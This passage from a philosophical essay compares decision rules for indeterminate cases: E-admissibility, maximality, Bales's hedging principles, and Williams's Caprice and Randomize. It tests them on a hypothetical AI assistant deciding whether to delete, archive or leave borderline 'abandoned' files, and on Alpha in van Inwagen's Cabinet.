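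The least-regret rule gives a sensible answer for the folder, but that answer can depend on options nobody should take. Suppose the assistant could also wipe the backups, which would be worth 40 if deletion is permitted and −200 if it is forbidden. The best option if deletion is permitted is now worth 40, so the largest regrets become 30 for Delete, 33 for Archive, 40 for Leave and 200 for wiping the backups. The rule now picks Delete instead of Archive. It is very hard to see why adding a reckless option should change that choice.

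### Filling in the set

If we add the credences between 0 and 1 to the set {0, 1}, E-admissibility no longer excludes Archive, which is best from 0.3 to 0.9. The other rules in the table give the same answers as before, because each option's expected value is linear in the credence. An option that is ahead at both 0 and 1 is therefore ahead at every credence between them. The lowest and highest values and the largest regrets also occur at 0 and 1, and spreading weight evenly over the interval gives the same average as splitting it evenly between 0 and 1.

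Under E-admissibility, then, whether the assistant may archive the files depends on how far indeterminacy resembles uncertainty. If the assistant is uncertain in the ordinary way, with a credence of 0.5, it must archive them. If its attitude is like that of someone with very thin evidence, whose set contains every credence, it may archive them. If the set contains only one credence for each sharpening, it may not. Williams takes the last view, and calls adding other credences to the set for indeterminate matters "utterly ad hoc".

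Maximality allows every option that E-admissibility allows, and sometimes others (*Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, 2018). Archive is one of these others when the set is {0, 1}, but the two rules can differ even when the set contains every credence from 0 to 1. Suppose the assistant could compress the files where they are, which would be worth 1 if deletion is permitted and −2 if it is forbidden. Leave is better than Compress at every credence below 2/3, and Archive is better at every credence above 1/7, so Compress is never best. Maximality still allows it, because no single alternative is better at every credence. Compress beats Leave at credence 1, and it beats both Archive and Delete at credence 0.

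Archive is a sensible compromise and Compress is a pointless one. E-admissibility with a filled-in set distinguishes them and maximality doesn't.

### How much maximality allows

Some people who want to do good on a very large scale use maximality because they think they can't assign precise probabilities to the distant effects of their actions. The online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* opens by presenting maximality as a natural extension of expected value and tracing it to Amartya Sen (1970). It also links to a paper by Andreas Mogensen (2020), who compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Bed nets save children's lives, but they may also change how fast a population grows, which could affect natural resources, wild animals and economic growth for a very long time. Different credences that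 seem reasonable favour different charities, so maximality allows either gift.

A critic in the discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* objects that if the set of probabilities is wide enough to represent real ignorance, "basically everything becomes permissible". The critic similarly objects that under worst-case rules every option looks catastrophic, so one can only pick the least bad.

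Defenders can reply that maximality is this permissive only about remote consequences. No reasonable credence makes it safer to walk along the middle of a road than on the pavement, so maximality still forbids that. When it leaves several options open, people can choose among them for other reasons, such as a duty to people who are suffering now. That is a fair reply in Mogensen's example, where the credences concern only the total effect on welfare and other reasons haven't yet been counted. It doesn't help the assistant, because the folder table is supposed to count everything that matters, including the wrong of deleting without permission and the irritation of colleagues, so no other reasons remain for choosing between the options. If the assistant prefers Archive because its colleagues can restore the files, it is counting the same advantage twice.

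### Alice, Bertha and five principles

Bales starts from sharpenings, without any credences, and considers five principles about which options are choiceworthy. In all of them, "permissible" means best or tied for best, and an option is indeterminately permissible if it is best on some sharpenings but not others.

| Principle | Which options are choiceworthy |
|---|---|
| Conservative | Determinately permissible options are, determinately impermissible ones aren't, and there is no fact about the rest |
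| Liberal | Only the determinately permissible options, or, if there are none, all the indeterminately permissible ones |
| Modest | The determinately permissible options, and any indeterminately permissible option that no alternative dominates |
| Ordinal Hedging | Every option that no alternative dominates |
| Cardinal Hedging | The options with the highest total value across the sharpenings |

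Liberal comes from Williams, who argues that if someone chooses an option that is best on one sharpening, a critic can fault the choice only by setting that sharpening aside. A critic who takes no side on the borderline question therefore has no grounds for complaint.

In Bales's counterexample, Alice is about to step into the same sort of machine as Alpha, and it is indeterminate whether After-Alice, the woman who steps out, will be Alice. Alice has three options. With Wealth, After-Alice gets $20,000. With Pittance, she gets $1. With Generous, she watches Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice hates Bob and would rather he were poor, but if she watches him being paid, family duty makes her value his money as much as her own. She doesn't care what strangers receive.

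If After-Alice is Alice, Generous is best, then Wealth, then Pittance. If After-Alice is somebody else, Wealth and Pittance are equally good and Generous is worst. Liberal makes Pittance choiceworthy, because it is tied for best on one sharpening and no option is best on both. On Conservative, there is no fact about whether Pittance is choiceworthy. But it would be absurd for Alice to choose Pittance and take the $1, since Wealth is much better on one sharpening and no worse on the other. Bales concludes that an option dominated in this way is never choiceworthy. A neutral critic can fault Pittance after all, by comparing it with Wealth across both sharpenings.

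Modest and the two hedging principles all exclude Pittance. Modest also excludes options like Archive, which come second on both sharpenings, but Ordinal Hedging allows them whenever nothing dominates them.

Ordinal Hedging can be too generous, as Bertha's case shows. Bertha is entirely selfish and will enter the machine in a week.

| | After-Bertha is Bertha | After-Bertha is someone else | Total |
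|---|---|---|---|
| Before: Bertha gets $100 now | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both: each gets $50.01 | 100.02 | 50.01 | 150.03 |
| After: After-Bertha gets $1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Both beats Before on one sharpening and After on the other, so no alternative dominates it and Ordinal Hedging allows it. But Both gains only two cents over Before on the first sharpening and loses $49.99 on the second, which makes it a very poor hedge. Cardinal Hedging adds up the values and selects After.

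Cardinal Hedging, which is the same as the equal-weights rule, also picks Archive in the folder case, where the totals are −20 for Delete, 4 for Archive and 0 for Leave. Bales allows that some sharpenings might deserve more weight than others. If After-Alice were extremely similar to Alice, for instance, it would be natural to give more weight to the sharpening on which they are the same person. In the folder case, Archive would still have the highest total if the sharpenings that permit deletion had between 30 and 90 per cent of the weight.

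But Cardinal Hedging is very demanding. For the donor choosing between two charities, with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the arts, the arts gift totals 30 and the homeless gift 37.5, so the donor must give to the homeless. A slightly larger arts gift would total 33, and the donor would still have to give to the homeless. If the totals had been equal, the smallest improvement to either gift would have made that gift required. Anyone who takes the small-improvement argument seriously will think that the donor may give to either charity, both before and after the improvement.

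E-admissibility suggests a less demanding principle, which Bales doesn't discuss: an option is choiceworthy if and only if it has the highest total under some assignment of positive weights to the sharpenings. This allows Archive, which has the highest total at equal weights, and it allows the donor to choose either gift. It excludes Pittance, because Wealth has a higher total whenever the first sharpening has any weight. It also excludes Both. Both beats Before only if the first sharpening has more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, but After is then worth over $999 and beats Both.

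| Principle | Pittance | Both | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | No fact | No | No |
| Liberal | Yes | No | No |
| Modest | No | No | No |
| Ordinal Hedging | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cardinal Hedging | No | No | Yes |
| Best under some positive weights | No | No | Yes |

The last principle also has the advantage of not needing a common scale for values across sharpenings. Cardinal Hedging needs one because it adds those values up, and Bales concedes that its defenders have to explain where the values come from. Suppose we had measured the forbidden column in units a tenth of the size, so that Delete was worth −300 there and Archive −30. Equal weights would then favour Leave, but Archive would still be best if the permitting sharpenings had between about 81 and 99 per cent of the weight. Rescaling a column changes which weights make an option best, but not whether any positive weights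 do. The drawback is that the principle often leaves several options open. Bertha may choose either Before or After, and the assistant may choose any of its three options.

### The case against compromise

Bales leaves readers to decide whether an option like Archive can ever be choiceworthy. One argument that it can't is that "choiceworthy" and "permissible" are linked by their meanings, so a determinately impermissible option can't be choiceworthy. But perhaps our conventions for using these words weren't made with indeterminate cases in mind, and leave open whether the link holds in those cases only.

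This argument would also rule out archiving in version U and drug A in Jill's case, which are plainly the right choices. If the meaning of "choiceworthy" allows hedging in those cases, something else has to rule it out in version I.

Williams can make a more careful argument. His decision theory starts from the principle that an action is impermissible if it maximizes expected value at none of the credences in the agent's set. This doesn't rule out Jill's choice of drug A, because her credence is 0.5 and drug A is best at 0.5. It does rule out the assistant's choice of Archive, because the credences in its set are 0 and 1 and Archive isn't best at either. Williams says the resulting account has an "anti-compromise stance". So he can accept hedging under uncertainty and reject it under indeterminacy without contradicting himself.

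This shows that the position is consistent, but not that every reasonable choice must be best at some credence in the set. Changing the payoffs makes that requirement hard to believe. Suppose archiving were worth 9.9 if deletion is permitted and −0.1 if it is forbidden. The principle would still exclude archiving, even though it comes within 0.1 points of the best outcome either way. The assistant would have to delete the files, and be 30 points worse off if deletion is forbidden, or leave them, and miss 10 points if it is permitted. Its reason for not archiving would be that 0.5 isn't an admissible credence, which seems far too weak.

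Isaac Levi added a second stage to E-admissibility, in which the chooser takes the admissible option with the best worst case. In version I, this is Leave. Williams is intrigued by the idea that such rules describe faults other than impermissibility, so that a permissible choice could still be reckless, biased or overcautious. That seems right about Delete, which is reckless here, and one could call Leave overcautious. But the first stage has already removed Archive, which is neither reckless nor overcautious.

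A compromise is only worth choosing, though, if it avoids some of the loss on a sharpening where the bolder option does badly. An absolutist who can't tell whether they promised to vote for Mary might think of abstaining. If they promised, abstaining breaks the promise just as voting for Fred would, and an absolutist may count all broken promises as equally forbidden. If they didn't promise, voting for Fred is better because of his policies. Voting for Fred then dominates abstaining.

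### Indeterminate verdicts about what to do

Susanna Rinard accepts that there may be no answer to whether an act is permissible. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015), she treats a set of credences like a set of sharpenings. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible at every credence in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible at every one. If it is permissible at some and not at others, whether the act is permissible is indeterminate. She thinks people have overlooked this view because they assume that a decision theory must sort every act into the permissible and the impermissible.

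Under Rinard's rule, archiving the files in version I would be determinately irrational, and it would be indeterminate whether deleting them or leaving them is rational. This may describe the assistant's situation accurately, but it doesn't help the assistant decide what to do. Williams makes this complaint. He argues that if the rule is right, whenever it is indeterminate what one morally ought to do, it is also indeterminate what one ought to decide, which makes the original problem worse.

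Bales finds Conservative implicit in Rinard's account, and Pittance is a problem for both. At credence 0 in "After-Alice is Alice", Wealth and Pittance have the same expected value, so on Rinard's view it is indeterminate whether Alice may take the $1. Bales suggests that a defender of Conservative could reply that there is no fact about whether Pittance is choiceworthy, and that our reluctance to choose it only reveals something about our psychology. This reply is hard to accept when the choice is between $1 and $20,000.

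In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss argues that decision theory for people with imprecise credences should mirror decision theory for people in moral dilemmas, and she develops permissive norms for both. Under such norms, the assistant could count both Delete and Leave as allowed, instead of waiting when waiting won't produce a verdict.

### The spoon, the fork and the knife

Williams has two simpler tests for any rule. Bower birds collect blue objects, and you have promised to bring one of them something blue. In the first test, you choose between a spoon that is clearly blue and a fork that is borderline between green and blue, and you should obviously bring the spoon. In the second, you choose between the same fork and a knife that is clearly red, and you should obviously bring the fork.

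Suppose that only the promise matters, and that keeping it is worth 1 and breaking it is worth 0. Then the spoon is worth 1 on every sharpening of "blue", and the knife is worth 0 on every sharpening. The fork is worth 1 on some sharpenings and 0 on the others.

| Rule | Spoon or fork? | Fork or knife? |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility with the set {0, 1} | Either | Either |
| Maximality, interval dominance | Either | Either |
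| Worst case | Spoon | Either |
| Best case | Either | Fork |
| Least regret, equal weights | Spoon | Fork |
| Conservative, Rinard's rule | Spoon is fine, no fact about the fork | Fork is fine, no fact about the knife |
| Liberal, Modest, both hedging principles | Spoon | Fork |
| Best under some positive weights | Spoon | Fork |

A surprising number of rules fail these easy tests, always because of ties. If the fork counts as blue, it is as good as the spoon, so it ties for best at one credence. If it doesn't, bringing either the fork or the knife breaks the promise, so those two tie. Walley added a condition that excludes dominated options, which fixes both E-admissibility and maximality. *Normal form backward induction* can omit this condition because the paper assumes that every probability is above zero, so an option that is worse in one possible case and no better in any other has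 a lower expected value. The positive weights in the last row have the same effect.

Williams's own rule makes a choice decision-permissible if and only if it isn't determinately impermissible. In these examples, "impermissible" means that the choice breaks the promise. The rule therefore excludes the knife but allows both the spoon and the fork. Williams explains why the spoon is preferable by what the choice shows about the person. Someone who brings the fork may keep the promise, but they keep it unreliably, just as an unreliable coffee machine sometimes makes a great cup. A moral person avoids relying on such a process when they can. This explains why one should bring the spoon, but it treats bringing the fork as a flaw in the chooser and implies that nothing is wrong with the choice itself. Anyone who accepts that dominated options are never choiceworthy has a simpler explanation.

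Williams also applies the tests to theories about whether borderline claims are true. If such claims are neither true nor false, the rule "do only what is permitted" allows neither the fork nor the knife, and the rule "avoid what is forbidden" treats the fork and the spoon as equally acceptable. If borderline claims are both true and false, each rule has the problem the other had before. A theory on which truth comes in degrees does better, because you can choose whichever option is permissible to the highest degree, which is the spoon in the first test and the fork in the second.

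The rule of choosing the option with the highest degree of permissibility also has a problem, because it rules out Archive in the folder case. If "permissible" means best, Archive is permissible to degree 0, while Delete and Leave are each permissible to degree 0.5, so the assistant would have to choose one of those two. Williams points out that the corresponding rule for uncertainty, choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible, is known to fail in cases like Jill's.

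Sometimes the wording of the underlying rule makes a special decision rule unnecessary. Williams imagines that an outcome's value to the bird is the number of blue objects in it. The bird can peck right to make one blue object, or left to make two that are borderline blue. Pecking left adds 2 on some sharpenings and 0 on others. Suppose instead that the value is the number of objects of which it is *true* that they are blue. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, pecking left adds 0, so the bird should peck right. If they are both true and false, pecking left adds 2, so the bird should peck left. If truth comes in degrees, the rule could add up the degrees. Pecking left would then add 1.2 if both objects are blue to degree 0.6, but 0.8 if both are blue to degree 0.4.

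In each of these theories the value is exact, and the bird case needs no special rule for indeterminacy. Williams acknowledges that the method has limits. It doesn't extend naturally to the two charities, where the difficulty is how to weigh one good against another. "True" may also have borderline cases. If the ordinary laws of logic and truth hold for vague words, the two wordings are equivalent and the indeterminacy remains.

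### When "permissible" only means "allowed"

Bales's principles are about options that are best, while the assistant's instruction is about what it may do. An assistant that applied Liberal directly to its instruction would reason that leaving the files and archiving them are both determinately permissible, but deleting them is only indeterminately permissible. It would conclude that it must not delete them.

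Suppose that archiving is impossible and the disk is almost full, so leaving the files will stop everybody's work. Leave is now worth −40 in both columns, and Delete is still worth 10 or −30. Deleting the files is better on every sharpening, by 50 points or by 10, so all seven rules in the first table require it. Liberal, applied to what the instruction allows, still forbids it, and would do so even if the loss from leaving the files were a thousand times greater.

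This is a serious fault in the translated principle, though not in Liberal as Bales states it. Liberal gives priority to determinately permissible options because it seems absurd to choose anything else when one is available. That reasoning is correct if "permissible" means best, because a determinately permissible option is then best on every sharpening and so dominates any option that is best on only some. It fails if "permissible" only means allowed, because Leave can be allowed on every sharpening and still be a terrible choice.

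Modest has a similar problem. On the translated version, Delete is choiceworthy in the full-disk case, as it should be, but so is Leave, just because the instruction allows it. The instruction restricts only deletion, so it also determinately allows the assistant to give every file in the folder a random name, and both translated principles would make that choiceworthy. The principles that compare values avoid these results. The instruction enters them through the −30 for breaking it, and permission doesn't count as a reason to do something.

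The translated version of Liberal doesn't follow even if the instruction is absolute, so that the assistant should never delete files without permission, whatever happens to the disk. The assistant ought to leave the files on the sharpenings that forbid deletion, and ought to delete them on the sharpenings that permit it, because deletion is then the better option. So neither choice is determinately what it ought to do, and Liberal in its original sense allows both.

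The objector needs a further principle to justify a ban. Williams mentions one but doesn't pursue it. Some philosophers hold that if it is wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about, and one could extend this from risk to indeterminacy. It would then be wrong to delete the files unless the deletion was determinately not forbidden. That would justify the assistant's letting the disk fill up, but only if a borderline breach of the instruction is as strictly forbidden as a clear one. Nothing in the word "abandoned" or in the instruction implies that.

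## Choosing arbitrarily by Caprice and Randomize

Many decision rules leave more than one option open. For example, E-admissibility with the set {0, 1} lets the assistant in version I either delete the files or leave them. The assistant still has to do one or the other, and neither the log nor the instruction gives it a reason to prefer one. Williams argues that it should choose arbitrarily, and he explains what that means through the story of Alpha and the broker.

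### Alpha in the Cabinet

The machine that Alpha steps into comes from Peter van Inwagen's *Material Beings* (1990), which calls it the Cabinet. A pinprick doesn't end your life, but a bomb that blows you to pieces does, even if God puts the pieces back together. Van Inwagen argues that for some disruptions between these two, it is indeterminate whether you survive. The Cabinet's dials are set to cause one of these. Alpha goes in, and we name the person who comes out Omega. There is definitely one person before and one after, but it is indeterminate whether they are the same person.

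The broker wants about $100 from Alpha now and will pay Omega thousands. If Alpha were sure that he was Omega, he would invest at once. If he were sure that he wasn't, he would spend the money on a few last nights of partying. Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a value of −100, the years after it +100, the riches +100 and the party +10. Adding these up gives the familiar table:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
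|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

In a chancy Cabinet, which has an even chance of destroying Alpha and producing somebody else, investing has the higher expected value (0 against −40, as before). If Alpha invests, he always misses the party, which is worth 10, and has an even chance of getting the riches, so investing is worthwhile whenever the riches are worth more than 20. The original Cabinet has no such chances, so Alpha can't calculate a cutoff this way.

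### Four patterns of behaviour

To see what advice one could give Alpha, Williams imagines making him the offer many times. The broker could approach duplicates of Alpha, or wipe his memory after each offer, and could also vary the prize. Alpha's choices might then follow one of four patterns:

| Pattern | What Alpha does |
|---|---|
| Universal Acceptance | Invests every time, whatever the prize |
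| Universal Rejection | Rejects every time, whatever the prize |
| Threshold | Rejects every prize below a certain size and accepts every prize above it |
| Inconstancy | Sometimes invests and sometimes rejects, even when the prize is the same |

Williams favours Inconstancy. His published paper only sketches an argument for it, because his main aim there is to explain how inconstant behaviour could be rational. Williams gave a fuller version in a 2013 draft, which starts from two premises. One is that personal identity is what matters in survival, so that a selfish person should care how somebody fares in the future if and only if that somebody is himself. The other is that indeterminacy gives us no reason to abandon classical logic, in which every claim is either true or false. The argument then eliminates the alternatives:

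1. Suppose Alpha ought always to reject the offer. Omega's welfare then shouldn't count for him at all, so by the premise about identity he is not Omega. But the story says that this is indeterminate.
2. Suppose he ought always to accept. Omega's welfare then should count for him, so he is Omega, which contradicts the story again.
3. Suppose he ought to have a threshold. Omega's welfare then counts, but at a discount. Williams thinks the best way to reconcile this with the premise about identity is David Lewis's, on which "Alpha is Omega" is true to some degree. That conflicts with the premise about logic.
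4. Only Inconstancy is left.

Epistemicists can reject step 3, because they think ordinary uncertainty produces a threshold. Derek Parfit would reject the premise about identity, because he thinks what matters is how far Omega's memories and plans continue Alpha's. That is a matter of degree, so Alpha may care about Omega to some degree.

Step 1 also seems too quick, because a person can reject every offer of this kind and still give Omega's welfare some weight. An Alpha who follows the worst-case rule will always turn the broker down, since −90 is better than −100 however large the prize is. But if the investment were free, he could take it because it might benefit him and couldn't hurt him, whereas someone certain that he wasn't Omega would have no reason to take it.

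Even if the argument succeeds for survival, it establishes nothing about "abandoned". Williams thinks indeterminacy may call for different responses in different areas, and he is wary of generalizing from survival. But he thinks his model suits indeterminacy in the law.

### From Caprice to Randomize

An inconstant Alpha needs a rule that allows him both options. Williams takes one from Brian Weatherson's manuscript *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, which concludes that existing proposals for people with imprecise credences are incoherent and offers a more modest one, Caprice. Caprice allows an option if and only if it is best according to at least one credence function in the chooser's set. This is E-admissibility without Levi's second stage. Weatherson applies the rule to whole courses of action, which matters when the broker comes back with a second offer. Weirich (2021)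 defends a similar rule for people who lack precise probabilities or utilities. He argues that no consideration supports a stricter requirement, as long as the description of each outcome includes the risk involved.

For Alpha, investing is best if he is Omega and rejecting is best if he isn't, so Caprice allows both. Caprice therefore permits inconstant behaviour but doesn't lead us to expect it. An Alpha who stubbornly acted as if he were Omega every time would also satisfy the rule. So would a pessimist who always rejected the offer, an optimist who always accepted it, and someone who assumed he was Omega only when the prize was large enough.

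Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize. If one act is best on a share k of the sharpenings and another is best on the rest, one should do the first with chance k and the second with chance 1 − k. If Alpha is Omega on 70 per cent of the sharpenings, he should invest with a chance of 0.7. In version I, the design files are abandoned on two of the four listed sharpenings, so the assistant should delete them with a chance of 0.5 and otherwise leave them. Archive is best on none of the four, so its chance is 0.

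Randomize needs a further clause for ties. If two acts are equally good on a sharpening, Williams assigns that sharpening's weight to the pair, and if the random process selects the pair, the agent has whatever discretion people usually have between equally good options. This clause doesn't solve the bower bird case. Suppose the spoon is clearly blue and the fork is blue on 60 per cent of the sharpenings. The two are then tied on those sharpenings, so if the process selects the pair, the bird's friend might choose the fork. Like Caprice, Randomize needs an additional ban on dominated options.

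Randomize does better as an account of how people talk about borderline cases. Williams treats an assertion as an act worth +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. In a row of colour patches that shades gradually from red to orange, a speaker who randomizes will probably call a patch red if most sharpenings count it as red. If the sharpenings are evenly split, the speaker is equally likely to call it red or not red. This fits the familiar observation that competent speakers give different verdicts on the same borderline patch.

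Randomize also helps explain why the sorites argument is so tempting. Suppose there are 100 admissible places for the boundary between red and not red, all with equal weight. A speaker who is asked whether a particular patch is red and the next one isn't has a 0.99 chance of saying no. The same is true for every other pair of neighbours, so the speaker is very likely to accept each premise when it comes up alone. But every sharpening puts the boundary somewhere, so the speaker has no chance of accepting all the premises as a single claim. Williams contrasts this with Williamson's epistemicism, on which one should think that a boundary between any given pair is very unlikely but shouldn't flatly deny it.

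But the model leaves out the option of declining to answer, which people often take. If silence is worth 0 on every sharpening, it is never best, since on each one either "red" or "not red" is worth +1. Caprice would therefore forbid a speaker to stay silent about a perfectly balanced patch. That seems wrong, for much the same reason that it seems wrong to forbid the assistant to archive the files.

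### Choosing at random and tossing a coin

Randomize doesn't tell Alpha to toss a coin. In fact, Caprice forbids it. Suppose heads means that he invests and tails means that he rejects the offer:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |
| Toss a coin | +55 | −95 |

On each sharpening, tossing the coin has the average value of the other two options, so it is worse than one of them. If someone paid Alpha a small sum, worth 1 on the same scale, to toss the coin, the toss would still have values of only +56 and −94. The payment would have to be worth at least 5 for the toss to match rejecting on the sharpening where he isn't Omega.

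When Alpha chooses at random, by contrast, he chooses either to invest or to reject, and each of these is best on some sharpening. Williams explains that random choice is a way of choosing, like choosing quickly or confidently. Alpha has no settled disposition beforehand to choose one option over the other, but the option he chooses doesn't itself involve chance. Someone who tosses a coin, or who asks a friend to toss it and act on the result, has chosen a third option, a lottery between the other two.

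The difference is easy to miss in ordinary life. If you have to take one of two equally attractive cupcakes, people may advise you to choose at random. The sensible interpretation is that you should just take one, not that you should add tossing a coin to your options and then prefer it. Tossing a coin would be exactly as good as taking the left-hand cupcake, so adding it would only turn a two-way tie into a three-way tie.

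But with cupcakes it doesn't matter whether one decides in person or tosses a coin. In the Cabinet, the first is required and the second forbidden, although both give the same chances of the same outcomes. Williams admits that this preference for deciding in person is puzzling as well as intriguing, but knows of no argument that it is mistaken. On his explanation, someone who invests takes a side on the borderline question, whereas someone who tosses a coin tries to stay neutral. This difference can affect the outcome when there are further choices to make.

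For software, the difference between Caprice and Randomize can look very small. If the assistant is a program, it presumably has to generate a random number to choose at random. Suppose it deletes the files whenever the number is below 0.5. We could say that it chose to delete them by a random process, or that it chose a lottery and the lottery came out in favour of deletion. If the verdict on its conduct depends on which description is right, we need an account of what makes one right, and reading the code may not give us one.

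### The same odds whatever the stakes

If Alpha is Omega, investing gains him 90 compared with rejecting. If he isn't, investing loses him 10. Randomize ignores the difference in size. It considers only which act is best on each sharpening, so the chance of investing stays the same when the prize changes, as long as the best act on each sharpening stays the same. Suppose that half the sharpenings make Alpha Omega:

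| Value of the riches | Gain from investing if Alpha is Omega | Loss if he is not | Chancy Cabinet with even odds | Randomize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 10 | Reject | Reject |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | Reject | Invest half the time |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | Invest | Invest half the time |
| 10,000 | 9,990 | 10 | Invest | Invest half the time |

The chance of investing jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the riches become worth more than the party, then stays at 0.5 however large the riches become. It is very hard to believe that Alpha should be as ready to give up an enormous fortune as a trivial one.

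Choosing arbitrarily is more troubling in medical cases. Williams describes a patient who is borderline between life and death. The doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. The expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. Williams accepts that, on his model, the doctor may not give the cheap treatment and must choose arbitrarily between the other two. If the sharpenings are evenly split, a doctor following Randomize would withhold treatment half the time. This would be true even if the excellent treatment cost very little, as long as giving it to a dead patient would be a waste.

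The least-regret rule is sensitive to stakes but doesn't use odds. Alpha's largest regret is 10 if he invests and 90 if he rejects, so under the rule he should invest. This answers a defender who objects that comparing a gain of 90 on one sharpening with a loss of 10 on another treats sharpenings as possibilities with odds attached. The rule does need a common scale of value for the two sharpenings, but the Cabinet has one, because Alpha's years, riches and parties are worth the same to him on both. The sharpenings differ only about whether he gets them.

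Randomize is also more demanding than Caprice. Suppose that deleting the files without permission is worth −30,000 instead of −30, and that archiving is impossible. Caprice permits an assistant to always leave borderline files alone, but Randomize requires a 0.5 chance of deleting them, so a reliably cautious assistant violates it. Weirich claims that nothing supports a stricter requirement than a Caprice-like rule, and that seems right here. The main reason to adopt Randomize was that it predicts inconstant behaviour, which counts in its favour only if rationality requires such behaviour.

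Randomize does badly in version I even with the original payoffs. A 0.5 chance of deleting the files and a 0.5 chance of leaving them has an expected value of 5 if deletion is permitted and −15 if it is forbidden. Archiving is worth 7 and −3 respectively. So anyone who accepted any one sharpening of "abandoned" would prefer that the assistant archive the files rather than randomize. Over 1,000 similar folders, randomizing would bring about 2,000 points less than archiving if such deletions are permitted, and about 12,000 less if they are forbidden. Williams could answer that the assistant never chooses between archiving and the mixture, since the mixture isn't an option. But this only means that the assistant has no opportunity to notice that its way of choosing does worse on every sharpening.

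Randomize also needs a way to measure shares of sharpenings. When there are infinitely many sharpenings, Williams appeals to whatever measure fixes how determinate a claim is. The choice between measuring cutoffs in months and in ratios made no difference to the expected-value calculation in the folder, but here it changes the assistant's chance of deleting the design files from about 0.42 to about 0.55.

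Caprice doesn't need a measure, but it gives one eccentric sharpening as much weight as a thousand sensible ones. Suppose that only one admissible definition in 1,000 counts files idle for five months as abandoned. Caprice would let the assistant delete such files freely. Under Randomize, the assistant would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being allowed to delete them, and that chance would fall smoothly towards 0 for files closer to being clearly not abandoned. It therefore seems reasonable to make some use of the share of definitions that count a file as abandoned, but one could use it to weight the payoffs, as in an expected-value calculation, which would also take the stakes into account.

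### Picking and drawing lots

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's *Picking and Choosing* (1977) distinguishes choosing, which is deciding on the basis of reasons, from picking, which is what people do when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives. People pick all the time, for example when they take one can from a row of identical soup cans. If they needed a reason to take one can rather than another, they could not take any.

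Alpha isn't indifferent in this sense. In a later account of small decisions, Ullmann-Margalit describes a bowl of candies that you believe to be identical, where your preferences over them are completely symmetrical. If one candy were slightly larger, you would have a reason to take it. But Alpha's preferences are asymmetrical on every sharpening, and adding 1 to the value of rejecting the offer wouldn't settle his choice. So the fact that we easily pick between soup cans doesn't show that we may decide matters of survival the same way. Williams notes, though, that the literature on picking also covers alternatives that are "in some respect incommensurable".

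Lotteries are another way to decide without reasons. The political theorist Peter Stone argues that a lottery is valuable because it keeps reasons out of a decision, including bad ones such as favouritism. This favours the procedure that Caprice forbids. Suppose the assistant must delete one of two borderline batches belonging to rival teams. If it makes an arbitrary choice in private, nobody can tell whether the choice was biased, whereas both teams can see that lots drawn in front of them are not. A supporter of Caprice can accommodate this by adding the value of fairness to the lottery's payoffs. In Alpha's table, an extra 5 points would be enough to make the coin permissible. But Alpha has nobody to be fair to, so he would need some other reason to use the coin.

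### Acts that are somewhat right

Williams randomizes because it is unsettled which act is best. Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, defends random choice because he thinks an act can be somewhat right and somewhat wrong. He calls this the gradualist hypothesis and contrasts it with the binary theory, on which every act that has a moral status is either entirely right or entirely wrong. On that theory, some wrong acts can still be worse than others, as murder is worse than speeding, but no wrong act is also partly right.

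One of his examples compares three acts by how much welfare they give Alice and Bob:

| Act | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 49 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A produces the most total welfare, and C is perfectly equal. B is best in neither respect but does very well in both. Peterson suggests that if welfare and equality both matter and neither reduces to the other, B might be right to degree 0.99, while A and C are each right to degree 0.5.

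The gradualist view treats compromises very differently than Randomize does. If "maximize welfare" and "maximize equality" were two sharpenings of "right", Caprice would forbid B, but on the gradualist view B is nearly entirely right. Someone could say the same of Archive, which comes close to serving both of the assistant's aims, keeping the folder tidy and staying within its instructions. In Williams's framework it is unsettled whether a borderline act is permissible, but on every sharpening it is either permissible or not. A gradualist can say that the act is definitely somewhat permissible. Peterson adds that his hypothesis doesn't require vagueness, since there could be a single category between right and wrong that has sharp boundaries.

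Peterson supports the hypothesis with surveys in which large majorities said that some acts were both right and wrong to some degree. These answers are evidence of how people talk, but respondents may only mean that there are good reasons on both sides, which someone who believes the binary theory can also say.

Peterson thinks that a person may do an act that is partly right and partly wrong only if they choose it at random, with a probability that reflects its degree of rightness. If one act is right to degree 0.6 and the other to degree 0.4, they should do the first with probability 0.6. An alternative is to always do whichever act is right to the highest degree.

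This is easy to apply when the degrees of rightness add up to 1, but in the example of Alice and Bob they add up to 1.99. If we scale them down, the chances are about 0.5 for B and 0.25 each for A and C. There would be a one in four chance of giving Alice and Bob nothing, when both could have had about 50. Choosing B is plainly better. Since B also has the highest degree of rightness, it is hard to see why we should ever choose an act with a lower degree.

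Betting gives the same impression. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $1 if a die lands on 1 to 4 and a bet that pays $1 if it lands on 5 or 6. Choosing the first bet every time wins two thirds of the time. Choosing each bet with a probability equal to its chance of winning wins only 5/9 of the time, because you take the worse bet a third of the time. The comparison isn't decisive, because degrees of rightness aren't chances of winning, but it puts the burden on Peterson to explain what random choice achieves.

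Peterson's answer involves sequences of choices. Suppose you can save a child by using one person as a means, which is right to degree 0.99, or save a child by using two people, which is right to degree 0.98. Only the second act puts you in a position to save more children later, so someone who always chooses the act with the highest degree of rightness will never reach that position. But the chance to save more children should presumably have already raised the second act's degree of rightness. Peterson also doesn't extend random choice to judges, who he thinks should follow precedent so that they treat like cases alike. An assistant that handles many people's files has a similar reason to avoid random choice.

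### Making up one's mind

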